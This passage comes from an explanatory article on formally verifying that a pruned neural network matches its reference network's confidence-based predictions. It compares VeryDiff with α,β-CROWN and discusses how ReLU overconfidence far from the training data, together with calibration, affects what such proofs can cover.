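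The thresholds matter more than the number of proofs. α,β-CROWN proved a guarantee for only ten of the networks, and VeryDiff's threshold was equal or lower for each of them. For three networks, the lowest threshold either tool could prove was 1 − 10⁻⁷, which requires a logit gap of about 16. The best result Teuber and colleagues describe is a 300-second proof at δ = 0.9 for a network with two layers of 20 neurons after 10% pruning. If R's average confidence matched its accuracy of about 75%, at least a fifth of the jets would still fall below 0.9.

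Difference bounds explain only a small part of VeryDiff's lead, since it certified 73 queries without them. They helped mainly at useful thresholds. Without them, VeryDiff didn't reach δ = 0.9 for any network, and on the pair just mentioned it covered only 19% of the box in ten minutes.

A second experiment used networks that distinguish two varieties of rice, for which the softmax condition is exact. On networks that were only pruned, VeryDiff certified 236 of 640 queries with difference bounds and 200 without them. On networks that were pruned and retrained, it certified 347 of 1,152 queries with the bounds and 339 without them. The speed-up was greatest when the two networks' weights were close.

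### When R is too confident

The property depends on R's confidence, which may not reliably indicate whether R is right. If R is confident near its class boundaries, a small shift in T's boundary is enough to violate the property at every realistic threshold δ. Raising δ until the proof succeeds may leave few inputs covered.

Large regions make this worse. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that these networks are almost always highly confident on inputs unlike their training data. A ReLU network is a single linear function far enough out in any direction, so its logit gaps usually keep growing. In the example with the factor of 10, R's confidence at x = 2 is already above 0.999999. A box spanning three standard deviations in each of 16 inputs contains many combinations that no real jet would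 produce, and T has to match R on them wherever R is confident.

Teuber and colleagues reply that an engineer who uses R as the reference already trusts it, including its confidence. This reply is weaker than it looks, because high test accuracy justifies trusting R's predicted classes but not its probabilities. They also point to calibration, which adjusts a network so that, for example, about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct.

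Calibration helps more with interpreting a result than with proving it. A common method divides all logits by one constant. With two classes and a constant of 2, a proof at δ = 0.99 becomes a proof at about 0.909, but it covers the same inputs. Changing which inputs receive high confidence requires changing R itself. Hein and colleagues train networks to have low confidence far from the data, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class that provably limits confidence there. Either change must be made before the comparison because it produces a new reference network.
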